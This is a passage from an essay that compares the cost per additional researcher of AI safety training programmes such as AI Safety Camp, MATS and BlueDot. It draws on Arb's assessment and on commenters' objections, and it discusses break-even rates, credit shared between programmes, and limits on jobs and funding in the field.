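| Survey, if the camp changed nobody who didn't reply | 1.6% | $78,500 |

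Holton and Yagudin thought 7.9% was the most reasonable figure and gave a range of 5% to 10% with 70% confidence. The number surprised Holton, who had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had really changed. He considered Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, typical of the researchers the camp had produced.

The range is fair for a sample this small, since eight people out of 101 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The lack of a comparison group in Arb's study is a bigger problem, because some of the eight might have started publishing anyway as interest in AI grew. Counting publications could also miss people who do safety work without publishing it.

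Holton and Yagudin based their cost estimate on the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed about 100 participants. That implies $600 to $3,000 per participant.

| Yearly budget | If 5% are additional | If 10% are additional |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Their headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the small budget with the low share and the large budget with the high one. This assumes that the extra money makes the camp twice as effective, which they don't argue. Actual spending on the tenth edition fell between the two budgets, at $1,260 per participant. With a share of 5% to 10%, that gives $12,600 to $25,200 per additional researcher, which supports the headline range.

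Paying organisers $10,000 a month would have raised the cost of that edition to about $1,570 per participant, or $15,700 to $31,400 per additional researcher. These are the better estimates for a funder who wants the camp to last.

### The $53,000 benchmark

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with Long-Term Future Fund grants that pay people to study AI safety. Those grants averaged $53,000 a year. They argued that the camp would cost the same or less per additional researcher, even if every grant had produced a researcher who wouldn't otherwise have become one.

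The comparison favours the grants by assuming that every recipient was additional, but its $53,000 figure is annualised. A six-month grant at that rate costs $26,500. If all recipients of six-month grants were additional, each additional researcher would cost less than the upper end of Arb's range for the camp. If half were, each would cost $53,000. The comparison therefore depends on how long the grants lasted and how many recipients would have entered the field anyway, and Arb estimated neither.

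Holton and Yagudin also asked whether a funder should spend about $80,000 on a year's work by an existing researcher or about $40,000 on creating a new one. They tentatively preferred creating a new one. The case for doing so is strongest if a company or government later pays that person's salary, because the original funder then gets the research without paying for it. If the same funder has to pay the salary, the new researcher's project must be better than whatever else the money could support.

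### Objections and replies

Kidd commented that this was a false choice, because a funder can't hire a good independent researcher until someone has trained one. He also thought Arb was wrong to count only conversions, since MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway. Arb agreed that the two programmes come at different stages and that their costs per researcher can't be compared cleanly. It said it had left out effects it couldn't measure, to keep the estimate conservative.

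One of the camp's organisers disliked the whole idea of stages. She wrote that participants arrive with very different amounts of experience, and that someone who led a project one year may join another person's project the next. Experienced people can't become additional researchers, so the 5% to 10% share will depend on how many of them take part.

Another commenter said the editions had differed too much in format, leadership and participants for Arb to assess them together. Arb replied that it had based its main estimate on three online editions for this reason. The figure is therefore defensible for those three, but the camp has changed a lot since. It grew from 32 participants in the fourth edition to 130 in the ninth, not counting project leads, and it no longer relies on established mentors.

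Oliver Habryka, who had assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, commented on the camp's appeal for funds. He judged the project leads of a later edition markedly worse than those of earlier years and didn't think the camp's past record was a good guide. An alumnus who now works at Apollo Research looked briefly at the projects in the ninth edition and thought they were no worse on average than those in his own edition. Both views are opinions rather than measurements, but if the share fell from 7.9% to 4%, each additional researcher would cost $39,000 at fair pay instead of $20,000.

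The critic who started that discussion also objected to counting researchers, arguing that a few people produce most of the valuable research. An organiser agreed that this matters and said she had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report. Until that report is available, the assessment is evidence of how many people enter the field, but it provides little evidence of how valuable their work is.

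### Break-even rates

The table uses $30,000, the top of Arb's headline range, as the most a funder would pay for an additional researcher. This choice is arbitrary, and doubling it would halve every rate. The last two columns include participants' and mentors' time, valued at the wages assumed earlier, and exclude stipends.

| Programme | Funder's full cost | Break-even rate | Cost with everyone's time | Break-even rate with everyone's time |
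|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | $700 | 2.3% | $1,750 | 6% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | $800 | 2.7% | $8,500 | 28% |
| AI Safety Camp, fairly paid | $1,570 | 5.2% | $5,600 | 19% |
| ML4Good | $2,430 | 8.1% | $4,700 | 16% |
| ARENA, 2025 grant | $12,350 | 41% | $19,100 | 64% |
| MATS, 2025–26 | $60,000 | 200% | $65,000 | 217% |

ML4Good's break-even rate is just under 6%, based on its direct cost of about $1,725 per participant. At full cost, it needs one or two additional researchers from each bootcamp of 20 people to break even.

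ARENA needs about 12 additional researchers from a cohort of 29, or 41%. That seems like a lot, since only 22 of its last 143 participants (15%) had a safety job or offer by the final day. It could still reach 41% if most of the others found safety work later and wouldn't have done so without the program.

MATS can't break even at this price, because covering its marginal cost alone would take 136 additional researchers for every 100 participants. At $100,000 per additional researcher, 41% of participants would have to become additional researchers to cover its marginal cost, and 60% to cover its full cost.

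Including everyone's time narrows the gaps between programs a lot. SPAR's break-even rate rises tenfold because most of the resources it uses are hours donated by mentors and mentees. A funder with a fixed budget can reasonably ignore those hours, but they matter when deciding whether the field as a whole should train more people this way, because mentors could spend them on research.

BlueDot Impact is the other programme with a usable estimate of its effect. It credited its 2022 course for 20 people working on AI safety, 5.8% of those it accepted. The course cost £440 per student, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 ($9,400 at $1.25 to the pound). At today's cost of about $700 per participant, the same share would mean about $12,000 for each person. Some of the 20 may not be researchers, because the estimate covers AI safety work in general.

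80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* makes a more cautious calculation. It counts more than 7,000 people reached by BlueDot, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. It supposes that the courses made each of these workers about 10% more likely to join the field, and treats that as equivalent to nearly 100 careers. That is 1.4% of the people reached, below BlueDot's break-even rate. At $700 per person reached, that works out to $49,000 per career.

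Two estimates for the same organisation, both from people who think well of it, differ by a factor of four. Neither is conclusive, because the 10% is an illustration rather than a finding and the 5.8% is BlueDot's judgement of its own course. Such differences matter most when the share of participants who are additional is small. An error of three percentage points could more than double the apparent cost of an additional researcher at BlueDot or AI Safety Camp, but would hardly change it for a fellowship where half the fellows were additional.

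### What fellowships do besides adding researchers

At $60,000 each, 100 MATS fellows cost $6 million. If only ten of them are additional, each additional researcher costs $600,000, about 30 times as much as at AI Safety Camp. A defender of MATS can argue for a lower figure in several ways.

Fellows do research during the program. Arb gives a figure of $80,000 for a year of grant-funded research, and at that rate a fellow's twelve weeks of work are worth about $18,500. Subtracting this leaves a training cost of $41,500 per fellow, or $415,000 per additional researcher. Kidd reports more than 120 papers from 446 alumni, and in his comment on Arb's assessment he guessed that the median fellow was slightly better than the median person the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2022. But some of these papers would have appeared anyway, and mentors gave up time on their own projects to supervise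 fellows.

Getting fellows into research sooner could matter more. A commenter on the Arb assessment pointed to a model from the Center for AI Safety that discounts research by 20% a year, because work done sooner is more useful. A year of research now counts as 1, next year's counts as 0.8, and ten years in a row add up to about 4.5. Starting a year earlier and stopping at the same date adds 1 to a total of 3.5, and that extra year is worth 22% of a ten-year career. If 70 of the 100 fellows start a year sooner because of MATS, the time they gain is worth about 16 additional researchers. Adding these to the original ten lowers the cost to about $160,000 each.

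The one-year gain is a guess. In MATS's alumni survey, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, which is too little evidence to support a year's gain for most fellows. Time saved should also be counted for cheap programmes. BlueDot said its course had helped 85 people who would have entered the field anyway. If it saved each of them three months, they would count as nearly five more researchers, and the cost per additional researcher would fall from £7,500 to about £6,100.

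The same discounting raises the effective cost of programmes that take people at an early stage. If someone needs three more years of study after AI Safety Camp before doing useful research, the value of that research falls by about half, as Arb noted, and the camp's effective cost doubles to between $31,000 and $63,000. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The essay's writer replied that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. If she is right, the discount for beginners is much smaller.

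Fellowships may also produce better researchers. In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, 63% of fellows said they had met a research collaborator through the programme, but only 8% said it had made their publication much better.

| How MATS helped | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
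| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

A stronger CV and a good reference certainly help the fellow. They help the field only if employers make better choices as a result.

Founders, who make up about a tenth of MATS's alumni, are the best argument for a high price. Besides Apollo Research, they have started Timaeus, another AI safety organisation. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, $143,000 from several donors, including Kidd, got Timaeus started in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. The grant reflects what one funder expects from the merged organisation, not its results.

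For MATS to reach $30,000 per additional researcher, its 100 fellows would need to be worth 138 additional researchers, after subtracting the value of their research. The newcomers and the people who started sooner account for about 26. If ten fellows found organisations or teams, three of which wouldn't otherwise exist, each of those three would have to be worth nearly 40 researchers to make up the difference. That is conceivable for an organisation like Apollo, which hires many people and brings in its own funding, but not for most small teams.

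The record of past founders may also be a poor guide to what an additional place will produce. Apollo and Timaeus came from the early cohorts, when there were fewer organisations to join and more gaps to fill. According to *When you donate can matter more than where*, the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than a marginal donation. A funder paying for the 121st fellow in a cohort shouldn't expect a one-in-ten chance of another organisation like Apollo or Timaeus.

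### Whom the remote programmes reach

A researcher who can't leave a job, a family or a country may not benefit from a better fellowship. AI Safety Camp's organisers say the part-time online format lets academics and software engineers try safety research while still employed. They also argue that no fellowship selects perfectly, so some capable people will always need another way into the field.

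The evidence for this comes mostly from individuals' accounts. The Apollo researcher who defended the camp said he might never have entered the field without it, and that four of the six people on his team had attended. Erik Leklem, a participant with a career in US national security, wrote under AI Safety Camp's appeal for its twelfth edition that the camp had played a big part in moving him towards full-time work on AI safety. But he described it as "further activating" him, so he was already interested.

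Some of the camp's participants later get into MATS, which the organisers take as a sign that the camp supports people whom MATS overlooks. It could equally mean that those people were always likely to succeed, or that the camp taught them enough to get in. To distinguish between these explanations, the organisers would need to know which participants MATS had rejected before they attended the camp.

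Nobody has published the share of remote participants who couldn't have taken an in-person place. Kairos and AI Safety Camp could find out by adding a question to their application forms. If the share were small, remote programmes would still be cheap, but funders would have less reason to see them as a separate route into the field.

### When several programmes count the same person

Many researchers go through two or three programmes before their first job. One commenter on Arb's assessment started with AI Safety Camp and took BlueDot's course alongside it, then attended MATS and then lived on a research grant. Kidd, of MATS, recommends that applicants take BlueDot's course first.

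When a researcher has attended more than one programme, each can truthfully list them among its alumni in the field. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, attended both AI Safety Camp and MATS, and both list Apollo among their alumni's achievements. Adding the programmes' totals would count him, and perhaps Apollo, twice.

The problem remains even if each programme counts only additional researchers. An engineer might take BlueDot's course, join AI Safety Camp and then go to MATS. If she has a 90% chance of becoming a safety researcher with all three and a 10% chance with none, together they add 80 percentage points. But each programme prepares her for the next, and skipping any one would greatly reduce her chances.

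| Programme | Cost | Her chance without it | Loss if she skips it | Share of the 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course | $700 | 40% | 50 points | 27 points |
| AI Safety Camp | $1,260 | 50% | 40 points | 21 points |
| MATS | $60,000 | 30% | 60 points | 32 points |
| All three | $61,960 | 10% | 80 points | 80 points |

The three separate losses add up to 150 points, nearly twice the real gain of 80, so the last column scales them down proportionally to total 80. The cost per additional researcher is then about $2,600 for the course, $5,900 for the camp and $188,000 for MATS. Using the full losses would give $1,400, $3,150 and $100,000.

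Which column to use depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to pay for her place on one programme, when the other two will run regardless, should use the full loss, because her chances would fall by that much without it. A funder who pays for all three should use the total of $61,960 for 80 points, or about $77,000 per additional researcher. The $1,400 figure for the course is not evidence that courses alone could replace the other programmes.

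Kidd suggested dividing credit between programmes using Shapley values, which average what each programme adds over every order in which the programmes could be combined. For three programmes, this requires estimating a participant's chances of becoming a researcher under each of the eight possible combinations. Nobody has good data for any of them, so the best available substitute is probably to ask alumni which programme they could least have done without. Arb planned to do this in its second report.

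Even without exact shares, this affects how to read the figures for cheap programmes. BlueDot's 20 additional people may have later needed a fellowship that someone else paid for. If half of them went on to MATS at $60,000 each, the cost of getting each of the 20 into the field rises from $9,400 to about $39,000.

### What $100,000 buys

| Programme | Places at full cost | Additional researchers, where an estimate exists | What is likely to run short next |
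|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2025–26 | 1.7 | No estimate | Mentors' time |
| ARENA | 8 | No estimate | Housing and teachers |
| ML4Good | 41 | No estimate | Permanent staff |
| AI Safety Camp, fairly paid | 64 | 3–6 | Organisers and good project leads |
| SPAR | 125 | No estimate | Mentors |
| BlueDot Impact | 143 | 2–8 | Suitable applicants |

An organiser with spare capacity can get more for its money than this. At MATS's marginal cost, $100,000 pays for two or three more fellows. At AI Safety Camp, $30,000 was enough to hire a third organiser and add ten projects, or about 40 people. BlueDot could in theory pay facilitators for at least 530 more learners, but at its 2025 acceptance rate it would need about 1,900 applications to fill those places. Accepting people it now rejects would be easier but would probably lower the share who go on to safety work.

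Kidd believes that training and mentorship limit the number of new researchers more than money does. An AI Safety Camp organiser was less sure but replied that if Kidd was right, funders should give more to both programmes. Some programmes also help train future mentors, a benefit that a count of participants does not measure. According to Kidd, several MATS mentors say the programme made them better research leaders, and several MATS alumni say the same about leading projects at AI Safety Camp and SPAR.

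Jobs may now be the tighter limit. 80,000 Hours estimates that just over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025. That is about half the number of research fellows likely to finish programmes in 2026. Some fellows will complete more than one fellowship, and others will return to a doctorate, but the field would still have to grow extremely fast to employ most of the rest.

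According to 80,000 Hours, employers still struggle to fill posts because few of the hundreds of applicants have the skills they want. An exceptional new researcher can therefore add a lot. But if half of the camp's additional researchers only took jobs that similar people would otherwise have filled, the cost of each net addition would double to between $31,000 and $63,000. The same rate of displacement would also double the cost at MATS, unless its fellows were strong enough to fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty, or started organisations that hired others.

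Ellen wrote in AI Safety Camp's own fundraising appeal that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to money for salaries and the management of organisations. A donor who agrees might do more with $100,000 by paying a trained researcher's salary for a year than by funding more training.

The largest funders are short of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that much of this money would otherwise sit unused. To move $30 million in $100,000 grants, a grantmaker would have to approve 300 a year. Large funders therefore have a reason to prefer programmes that can absorb millions at a time, even if a small programme adds each researcher at a lower cost. A donor with $100,000 to give and time to read a programme's budget doesn't have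 this constraint.
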